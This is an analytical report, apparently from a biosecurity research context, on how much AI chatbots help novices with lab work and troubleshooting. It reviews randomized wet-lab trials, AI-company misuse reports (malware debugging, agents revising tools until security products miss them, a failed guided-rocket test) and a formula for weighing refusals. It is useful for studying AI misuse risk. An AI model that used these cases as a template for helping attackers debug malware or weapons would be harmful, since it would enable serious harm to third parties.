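In other ways, the state programmes make the task look easier than it would be for one person. They had money, large teams and sometimes instructors, and leading specialists still needed years. Secrecy hampered them, because dividing staff into separate groups to avoid detection also stopped people learning from each other. Somebody working alone and in secret has no colleagues to learn from. A chatbot may make the most difference here, since that person could ask it for advice without having to find a specialist, though it might refuse to help.

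The evidence about students, by contrast, can understate how hard these skills are to learn alone. Students work with tested procedures, maintained equipment and prepared materials, and when an experiment fails, a supervisor often recognises the problem immediately. Degrees take years, so the number of graduates is better evidence of how many people can learn these skills than of how fast they can learn them. iGEM teams also generally have advisers and a laboratory. Amateurs who work at home are a closer comparison, but the ones who become known are the ones who succeeded.

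SecureBio's own estimates account for some of this, since they put manual techniques at days with supervision and weeks without it. The difference is likely to be larger for skills where beginners miss their own mistakes, because a supervisor can point these out. A model given live video might do the same if it can recognize the mistakes and the camera captures them.

So the Soviet institute's five years and the student course's few weeks are both poor estimates of how long a person working alone would need. Hands-on trials with novices can narrow that range for basic skills, but they last weeks, so they provide little evidence about skills that take years to learn.

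### Where conversation can replace experience

SecureBio's ranking suggests that a chatbot's inability to train a person's hands is less reassuring than some people think. Manual skills take practice, but they are quicker to learn than the other know-how and can be practised openly. A would-be biologist can learn to measure tiny volumes with coloured water, or take an evening class, without explaining why they want to know. Refusing to help with such skills would mostly inconvenience students.

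Of the skills in the ranking, diagnosis takes the longest to learn, but much of it is done in words, and models already beat most experts on written questions about it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also lists troubleshooting among the ways language models can substitute for know-how that used to take decades to acquire. If that is right, models help most with diagnosis, which takes years to learn, and least with the skills people can pick up in weeks.

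That would be too strong. Diagnosis includes noticing that something is wrong, which can take experience. SecureBio's time estimates are the judgement of experienced scientists, not measurements. The failures that take years to learn to diagnose are the ones that no documentation covers, and a system trained on documents should be weakest on those.

Most problems a beginner runs into have already happened to thousands of people, some of whom wrote about them in places the beginner would never think to look. Becoming an expert takes years partly because it requires building up a private stock of such cases, whereas a model has read a large number of published ones. A person whose bread fails for a common reason may therefore get from a short conversation what would otherwise take a long apprenticeship, while a master baker with a problem that is new to everyone may get only a list of things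 already tried.

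## What happened when novices worked in a real laboratory

Most of the trials described so far ended with a written plan. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices did the laboratory work themselves over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The group with models did no better on the main measure than the group with only the internet, though several smaller measures suggest that the models helped a little. A later study of the participants' notebooks suggests that the models didn't help more partly because they made mistakes.

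### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 sessions of four hours each. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models, which covered how to word requests and guard against invented facts. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

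The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that catch hazardous requests and replies. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. A firewall blocked the second group from using models, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later reported using AI tools occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

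The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. All used low-risk materials. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core series, which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but staff would not teach them, and they were not allowed to study at home.

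The assessors didn't know who had used a model, because two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over and participants went by invented names. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began, and its statistical plan before it learned who was in which group. After the sessions ended, it lowered the standard for success in virus production because its own staff could do no better with the supplies provided. It still didn't know who was in which group, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either one.

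### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the main outcome gives no sign that the models helped. If the models made no difference, the probability of a result at least this favourable to them would be 0.759 (the P-value).

Results on the individual tasks looked somewhat more favorable to the models. The table shows the observed success rates alongside those the team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

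| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | – | – | 7% | 10% |

Cell culture showed the largest gain, and molecular cloning was the only task on which the group with models did worse. The team had expected models to help most with cloning, part of which is computer work, and least with cell culture, which depends on careful handling.

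The exact figures for cell culture were 68.8% and 55.3%, with a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the P-value was 0.025. The team tested only for a benefit, which makes significance easier to reach than testing for harm as well. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, although each extra test makes it more likely that a low P-value will occur by chance. A benefit for cell culture is therefore likely but not firmly established.

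People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. For micropipetting, they needed five attempts instead of eight. Good troubleshooting or clearer instructions at the start could explain this pattern, and the trial can't separate the two. Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so the six-day difference partly reflects how they planned their time.

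Hong and colleagues then divided the four longer tasks into smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. The team's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the figure as 16 of 17.

Either count is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead at every step. Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is therefore much less convincing than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. The team used a statistical model suited to ordered steps and put the probability of a real advantage between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

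### Why the main result does not show that models made no difference

The trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, depends on how many participants succeed as well as how many take part, because comparing four successes with five provides very little information.

The team chose a sample of about 150 people, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish the core sequence. After far fewer finished, Hong and colleagues recalculated the study's statistical power using the success rate observed in the internet group.

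| Assumed true effect | Success, internet only | Success with models | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models double the odds | 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% |
| Models triple the odds | 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% |
| Effect assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |

Even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, which at these rates means nearly twice as many finishers, a trial like this one would have found no significant difference almost two-thirds of the time. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

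The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The result is evidence against very large effects. In the written tests by Zhang and colleagues and by AISI, models multiplied novices' odds of success by more than four. An effect of that size here would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%, and the trial would probably have detected it. The tasks and participants were different, but much of the advantage novices gained in the written tests seems not to have carried over to laboratory work.

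Finishing also seems to have depended heavily on who the participant was. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. Four people in one group and five in the other did so, compared with the roughly two per group expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. This suggests that the same people tended to do well at both. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. The main outcome therefore depends on a few strong performers, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can change it substantially.

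Even so, the result surprised subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), who had expected completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both rates, and the models' advantage most of all. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. They also thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift.

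### The pooled estimate

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. For example, if 20 in 100 novices complete a task unaided, about 28 in 100 would complete it with language models. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

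Pooling assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar to some degree, so the gain in cell culture raises the estimates for the other tasks. It raised the estimate for the core sequence from a raw ratio of 0.79 to 1.32. The assumption is reasonable if models help with laboratory work in general, but less reasonable if they help people look after cells and mislead them about cloning, and there is some evidence that they did.

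The pooled estimate is also weaker evidence than the registered outcome because the team decided on it after seeing how few people had finished. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing results can unintentionally settle on one that happens to show an effect. The team compared four versions of the statistical model by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to, and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. These checks address how the tasks were pooled, but not the late decision to pool them.

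The best single estimate from the trial is probably about 1.4, because it draws on far more data than the results of the nine participants who finished. It still needs to be confirmed by a new trial that preregisters the analysis.

### How the participants used the models

Participants with access to AI models sent them an average of 23 messages a day. They spent more time with the models than on any single website, and made fewer web searches than the group without access. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over the eight weeks.

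Forty per cent never uploaded an image. The true share may be lower, because the team couldn't export files from Claude's records and so counted only uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models.

Participants who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more images. This is weak evidence about whether the models' advice helped, because participants were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and people whose cells keep dying have more to ask about. The estimate for heavier use is also imprecise enough to allow for a considerable benefit.

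Both groups preferred YouTube to any single model, but this result also needs careful interpretation because people with models could divide their praise among several of them. Still, these people kept watching videos even though they could ask a model for help at any time. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

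Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so harder work in one group doesn't explain the difference.

The conversations show one likely reason for the disappointing results. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but cloning required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials, which they often got wrong. Participants with access to models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but did not submit correct requests any sooner.

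### What the notebooks showed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that compared a large body of conversations with what participants did next, to assess how much wrong advice mattered. The analysis focused on an early part of the cloning task that needs no laboratory work, in which participants chose a combination of materials from a list and a method for using them. A model with enough information should be able to answer this part completely.

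The original trial counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the correct ones, but many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right. Because only 12 people went on to succeed, the count made it seem that nearly all the difficulty lay in the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

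| People with access to models | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used a right combination in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a right method | 29 |
| Succeeded at cloning | 12 |

Thirty-one of the 60 ended up with a combination or method that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The success rate at the bench was 21% among the 56 people in the original count and 41% among the 29 who were correctly set up.

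Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%, and it is probably lower for an ordinary novice. People who worked out the right combination were probably more careful or more able than the 31 who didn't, and these qualities also help with lab work. Those 31 might have failed more often even with a correct set-up.

Counting only the last attempt raises the figure further. Anyone who succeeds has, by definition, a right combination in their last attempt, but someone who starts with a right combination, fails through clumsy handling and then switches to a wrong one is counted as having chosen wrongly. If ten of the 31 had done this, for instance, the success rate among people who had ever used a right combination would be 12 in 39, or 31%.

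Even at face value, the 41% success rate means that correct setup was often not enough. If all 60 people had been set up correctly and had succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That would be a large improvement but still only a third of the group, because 17 people never requested materials and most of the 60 who did would have failed at the bench. Showing uplift would also require the same count for the internet group.

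The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and were much worse at handling badly worded prompts. Both improvements should help novices more than experts.

But newer models still make mistakes when they plan a whole cloning project. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests complete experimental designs, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. Even with ten attempts at each task, it left 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks unsolved. The models tended to produce near misses that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check but a novice might not. GPT-6 Astra rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. Choosing items from a short list is a much narrower problem than designing a whole project, so newer models may well have mastered that without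 being able to design a project reliably.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial that gives a closer view of people at work. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024. Participants worked separately, and each had two attempts at a common three-day procedure using harmless materials.

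Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished all three days. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for only three of those four and two of those three, so one person in each group had completed every stage without making it.

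The groups also differed less than intended, because staff helped anyone who was stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another question to the model. The study therefore measured what novices could do with occasional expert help, which a novice working alone wouldn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't claim statistical significance.

The study's observations are more informative than its scores. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used ChatGPT through video and audio. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Some volunteers found its questions distracting or had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and most ended up relying on text. The text-only o1 didn't seem to invent buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

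A wrong instruction about a button is easy to notice, because the user can see that the button isn't there. A user who chooses the wrong materials for cloning sees no sign of the error until the work fails, perhaps days later, and even then it looks much like a mistake in handling. This may be why the volunteers in the pilot could report the model's errors, while finding the errors in the larger trial required a study of notebooks.

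### Unskilled hands, wrong advice or poor questions

Written tests had suggested that the models would help more. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the larger trial could use, had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants' lack of hands-on skill, their poor questions and the models' wrong advice could each explain part of the gap between those scores and the laboratory results.

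Lack of hands-on skill clearly accounts for some of the failures, since 17 of the 29 people who were correctly set up for cloning still didn't succeed. But it doesn't fit the pattern across tasks well. Students normally learn cell culture from a mentor, because it requires sterile handling and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it within eight weeks, and about four in five participants reached the required accuracy at micropipetting. These results support the argument by Jia and colleagues that basic manual techniques are not much of a barrier. If lack of manual skill had been the main reason the models added so little, they should have added least to cell culture and more to cloning, where part of the work is done on a screen.

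Wrong advice explains the most about that part of cloning, since about half of those who requested materials finished with a set-up that could not work. But people with only the internet succeeded at cloning about as often, so the models' mistakes don't seem to have left people much worse off than searching did. The mistakes explain the lack of a benefit better than they explain any harm. They also explain less about the other tasks, in which people with models were usually slightly ahead.

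Poor questions are the hardest cause to isolate, because they lead to wrong advice. The older models had trouble with badly worded prompts, and many people never sent a photograph, both of which fit this explanation. But people who had used language models more before the trial did not clearly benefit more from having them. That comparison is imprecise and covers only cell culture, and asking a chatbot for essay advice may not teach anyone what to ask about a failed experiment.

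In a post for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that the experiment measured the models' ability in combination with the participants' skill at using them. If many participants were slow to learn, the trial may understate what models could do for someone with months to practise. Software companies may also build tools around a model that prompt users for details they leave out.

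Wrong advice was probably the main reason that models failed to help with cloning in 2025, though poor questions caused an unknown share of that advice. Hands-on difficulties then kept successes low in both groups. Wrong advice will probably be overcome sooner than lack of manual skill, because new releases can correct it and better models can make up for some poor questions by asking users for missing details. Manual skill will still take practice, though the trial shows that many people can learn the basics in a few weeks.

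### What a repeat would need to test

A trial can only test the models that exist when it runs. No published trial of similar size seems to have tested 2026 models in a real laboratory yet, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing what future studies could find.

Time is a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark. But it took four people more than a year of full-time work, and developers released four leading models during the eight weeks of sessions alone. The post proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether scores on quicker tests still predict what people can do. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another model costs little. The 2025 trial also gives later ones a baseline for how unaided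 novices perform, which experts had previously disagreed about.

A repeat of the study could be more informative than the original if it separated the possible causes of failure. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants a correct set-up for cloning. That group's success rate would measure how much of the difficulty comes from the bench work, without the selection problem that affects the 41% figure.

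Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest that researchers deliberately mislabel a sample or leave out some of the supplies, creating an obstacle that people without a model might find hard to diagnose. A trial with a hidden fault like this could measure troubleshooting directly. Neither the pilot nor the larger trial included one, so their results combine troubleshooting with every other kind of help participants asked for.

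## Troubleshooting in software and in recorded cases of misuse

Software is the easiest thing for a model to troubleshoot, because a failure and the effect of a fix usually both show up within seconds. Most of the evidence from real misuse also comes from software, because AI companies have published many cases of people using models to write malware.

### From error message to fix

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club, who has never programmed, asks a model for a short program that adds up the membership fees in a spreadsheet. Forty members have paid 12.50 each and one hasn't paid. The program stops with the message "could not convert string to float: '12,50'" and a line number, which the treasurer pastes into the conversation. The model explains that somebody typed a comma instead of a decimal point, and supplies a corrected line. The second run stops at the empty cell of the member who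 hasn't paid, which takes another small fix. The third run finishes and prints a total of 1,000, twice the correct total of 500.

The treasurer needed no manual skill and could copy the error messages exactly without understanding them. A baker describing a dense loaf, by contrast, may forget to mention that the kitchen was cold.

The remaining fault is harder to find because it produces no error message. The last row of the spreadsheet already contains the sum of the fees, and the program has added it to the individual payments. Unless the treasurer works out that 40 times 12.50 is 500, they will report twice as much money as the club has. So people can mistake a failure for a success in software too, although software is much quicker to check.

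An agent can do all of this without the treasurer. It runs the program, reads the message, changes a line and runs it again. If it knows that the total should be 500, it can check that as well. It still needs a sensible goal, because an agent told only to get rid of the errors could skip every row it can't read, including the fees typed with commas. AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%, and models have improved a lot since then.

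In a laboratory, a person must carry out each attempt and report what happened, and a mistake may go unnoticed for days. In the earlier example with three faults, better diagnosis cut the average number of attempts from 16 to 6. That saves ten minutes if each attempt takes a minute, but a month if each takes three days, as in the Los Alamos pilot.

Although models troubleshoot software well, an experienced programmer may not gain much from any single fix, since trial and error takes little effort and everyone sees the same error messages. Troubleshooting help probably adds most to what someone like the treasurer can achieve, who couldn't have fixed any of the faults alone, even with more attempts.

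### People who seemed unable to debug their own code

In August 2025 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse it had found and stopped. The report included two cases of people who seemed to depend on Claude almost completely.

In one case, a seller in the UK offered, for 400 to 1,200 dollars, ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic wrote that the seller appeared unable to build the complex parts or troubleshoot problems without AI, yet was selling capable malware.

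The other case involved North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies, earning money for their government's weapons programmes. They didn't appear able to write code, debug it or even communicate professionally without Claude. They still kept their jobs, and their work seems to have satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with doing a job they already had, so they kept using it for help long after they were hired.

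The North Korean case is the stronger evidence of the two because its workers can be roughly compared with earlier ones, who trained for years at elite universities. That training probably limited how many workers the government could send. The case also fits the trial by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants wrote better code with ChatGPT but showed no lasting gain in skill.

However, people who can program also ask for this kind of help. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a similar user, who had ChatGPT debug code in several programming languages. Someone who asks a model to fix a bug may be unable to fix it alone or may just want to save time.

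OpenAI drew a much less alarming conclusion from another group of accounts, finding no evidence that ChatGPT had given the users capabilities or directions that they couldn't have got from public resources. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users with apparent links to Russian-speaking criminal groups who used ChatGPT mainly to prototype and troubleshoot parts of malicious programs. They returned to the same code across several conversations, and many of their requests required deep technical knowledge. The model refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for building blocks that also had innocent uses.

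This is the availability argument applied to debugging. It may well be right about these users, who seemed to know what they were doing. But OpenAI's test was whether the help existed elsewhere, and somebody could work out a fix for nearly every bug, including the treasurer's, from public documentation. The help given to the ransomware seller might also have been available elsewhere, and the seller might still have had no product without a model.

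Police in Australia have made a similar allegation. They say a chatbot helped a man write code and provided "coaching", according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). If that is accurate, the coaching sounds more like repeated help with a problem than a single answer.

### Reports from 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that malicious users, like ordinary users, most often use AI models for research and troubleshooting. It also described a shift towards agents that carry out parts of an attack themselves instead of advising a person.

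Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports the same shift: attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One person with stolen access to Claude broke into the systems of at least 14 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and had Claude develop and debug an attack program within a single session. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used AI agents to check whether security products detected its tools and to keep revising the tools until they went undetected.

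Anthropic writes that some criminals gave the model a general goal and often may not have understood the systems they were breaking into. The word "troubleshooting" fits such cases less well, because nobody asks for advice. The model removes the obstacle without teaching the person anything or even giving an explanation.

Guru, Moix and Klein, who work on these investigations, looked for wider patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the year to March 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), they found that 67% of the accounts had been used to develop malware with Claude, while only 6.5% had been used for help moving through a network the user had already entered. So most of the recorded help was with preparing attacks rather than adapting to surprises during them.

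They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. A user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score and accounted for about 8% of its variation, which fits Anthropic's claim about unsophisticated attackers. But the scores are Anthropic's own judgements of how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

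OpenAI's disclosures from 2026 offer less evidence about debugging. Its February report describes romance scams and covert influence campaigns, among other things. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarises an October disclosure that the Russian users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superior. They could probably have done this office work without help.

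### A weapons test that failed

Anthropic's September report also describes what may be the clearest published case of someone asking a model to troubleshoot a weapon. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop software for guided weapons. The group fired a rocket in a field test that appears to have failed, and within hours went back to Claude to find out why.

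The group could test much of its work as quickly as ordinary software because it could run its code in simulation. Like a laboratory experiment, the field test was slow and expensive, and the model could not observe it, so the users had to describe the result.

The case shows that people do bring failed physical attempts to a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot helped. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The users in the report's weapons development cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, so they were not novices. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so it could continue some of the work after Anthropic banned its accounts.

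### Criminal cases

Police and prosecutors have linked chatbots to several planned or completed attacks. Where they have disclosed the questions, suspects mostly asked for facts.

In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier whose rented truck had exploded outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning it. The police described factual questions, and OpenAI said the model had responded with publicly available information and warnings. According to an FBI affidavit, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program to look up explosives. Both men died, so neither was tried. Neither account describes the man asking a chatbot to diagnose a failed attempt.

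*ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Internetua, reports that in a Florida case, a 25-year-old bank analyst told ChatGPT he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's safety systems flagged the messages, which then reached the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The messages were evidence of his intent, but they don't appear to have included a request for technical help of either kind.

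Other cases are too vague to classify:

- Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from a counter-terrorism research centre, quotes the police allegation that he had used AI in the potential planning. The details are still secret.
- Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) connects ChatGPT with a "doomsday prepper" whose flat police raided, which led to the evacuation of 80 properties. A connection like this could mean one factual question or weeks of advice.
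- A civil lawsuit over one of Canada's worst school shootings quotes chat logs in a court filing. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the logs show ChatGPT helping the teenager to evade detection. That could describe general tips or advice fitted to her plan, and a claim in a lawsuit is not a court's finding.

Prosecutors also worry that chatbots could encourage violence. In the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), a coalition of state and local prosecutors asks AI companies for stronger protections. Much like the effect Sandbrink described, encouragement could lead more people to attempt an attack even if the chatbot gives no practical help.

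Troubleshooting is rare in these cases, perhaps partly because of what investigators look for. A factual question about explosives is easy to find in a chat log and explain to a jury, but a question about why something didn't work may look innocent, particularly if the user never says what the thing is for.

### How far the cases can be trusted

A company can study only the people who use its own models, many of whom also use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a single operation may use different models at different stages. If somebody debugs half a program with ChatGPT and the other half with a model running on their own computer, OpenAI will see two or three harmless-looking fixes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

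Recorded cases can overstate novices' share of misuse if novices are easier to catch than experts. Suppose that 100 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the company catches half of the novices but only a tenth of the experts. Novices will then make up 50 of the 60 known cases, or 83%, although they are only half of the people misusing the model. Anthropic similarly says that in biology, openly stated bad intentions often suggest that a user isn't very sophisticated.

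Choosing which cases to publish adds another bias, not necessarily in the same direction. Anthropic describes its September cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew enough about to classify. A user who asked for two fixes and left would probably appear in neither set, so these reports can't show how common dependence is.

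The hardest problem is that a chat log has no comparison group. It shows that a person received help, but uplift depends on how the same person would have done with other resources. Anthropic infers from the ransomware seller's questions that the seller couldn't troubleshoot alone, which is reasonable but uncertain. People ask models simple questions they could answer themselves because asking is easy. Someone who pastes in technical language they don't understand might also look more capable in a log than they are.

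Anthropic's own use of "uplift" doesn't solve this, because it refers to how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A skilled group could gain a great deal in all three without doing anything it couldn't have done before.

A ban could in principle provide the missing comparison between what a user can do with and without Claude. If a seller stopped releasing new versions after a ban, that would be fairly good evidence that the seller had depended on Claude. But a banned user may just move to another model or open a new account. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that resold AI access to biologists, the operator returned within days.

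## When a model should decline to troubleshoot

Trials and case reports show how much models' help adds across many people, but a model has to respond to one message at a time. It should consider whether its reply would move a harmful attempt past a point where it would otherwise stall. This is a better test than whether the facts in the reply are public, which is the test implied by the availability argument.

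Whether a reply goes beyond public information and whether it gets a stuck user moving are questions that often have the same answer. A model that supplies a boiling point found in any textbook does neither, because the user would soon have looked it up. But the friend's advice about the dense loaf got a baker unstuck although every fact in it was in print. A reply can also contain something unpublished and change very little, because the user would have found the same fix at the next attempt. Asking whether the user would have stalled therefore doesn't single out troubleshooting, since an obscure public fact can also get a stuck project moving and plenty of troubleshooting helps with problems the user would have solved anyway.

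*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test at OpenAI, based on whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier" to harmful action. Under this test, troubleshooting is one of the kinds of help that can do so.

The stalling question is about someone who means harm, but almost nobody who asks for help does. A "yes" is therefore a reason to look more closely at the request, and whether to decline still depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much a refusal would hurt everyone else.

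### Weighing one reply

A model usually can't tell the people who send a message apart, so its reply to one of them is in effect its reply to all of them. Let q be the share of them who intend harm, U the uplift (here, the rise in the chance that such a person brings the harm about), H the size of the harm in money, and B the average benefit of answering. Declining is the better choice when

q × U × H > B.

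As an invented example, take a harm of $10 billion, which is 1,000 deaths if each counts as $10 million, and a benefit of $20 per answer. The expected harm from one reply is then:

| Reply | U | q = one in a million | q = one in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public fact | 0.0001 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A diagnosis of a failed attempt | 0.01 | $100 | $10 |

The model should decline the diagnosis if one asker in a million means harm and give it if one in ten million does. It should give the public fact at either rate. The threshold for the diagnosis is one in five million, and nobody can estimate q, the share of askers who mean harm, anywhere near that precisely.

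Multiplying these numbers gives a rough check on whether they are plausible. If ten million people a year send this kind of message, a q of one in a million means ten of them are planning mass murder. With a U of 0.01, answering would cause one extra catastrophe every ten years. If q were one in ten million, it would cause one a century. If one every ten years seems absurdly high for a single type of question, that is a reason to choose a lower q or U. But the check is weak, because there have been few such attacks and capable models are recent.

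The other quantities are just as uncertain. Suppose q is between one in ten million and one in a million, U is between 0.001 and 0.05, and H is between $1 billion and $100 billion. The expected harm of a single reply is then between 10 cents and $5,000, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Another mistake is to take U from one event and H from another. Trials measure the chance of finishing a laboratory task, whereas H is the cost of an attack. If only one in 100 people who wanted to do harm and finished the task could then carry out the attack, a model that made finishing one percentage point more likely would have a U of 0.0001, not 0.01, and the expected harm in the example would fall from $100 to $1. It is also a mistake to set H to the worst outcome anybody can imagine without adjusting U. With an H of a trillion dollars, even the public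 fact would have an expected harm of $100, and the model would have to refuse to discuss information found in a school library.

Better measurement wouldn't settle every disagreement, because people also differ on how much risk is worth taking. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) write in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of when AI agents refuse biological work, that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and governance, and that no benchmark can prescribe one correct refusal rate. The formula is probably most useful for identifying which quantity people disagree about.

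### What should change the answer

Severity matters most, because H varies far more between requests than B does. Say a hobbyist asks why a practice lock won't open, and one in 100 people who ask this is a burglar, a much higher share than in the earlier example. If the advice raises a burglar's chance of success by 0.01 and a burglary costs $5,000, the expected harm is 50 cents per request. So a model can help with most requests even if a few people will misuse the answers.

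When a question is specific to a dangerous product, fewer honest people ask it, so q rises. The harm is also larger, and a fix that suits the product exactly is more useful to someone making it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) isolates this factor with three versions of each protein-design task that differ only in the biological target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. A model that treats the versions differently is therefore responding to the target.

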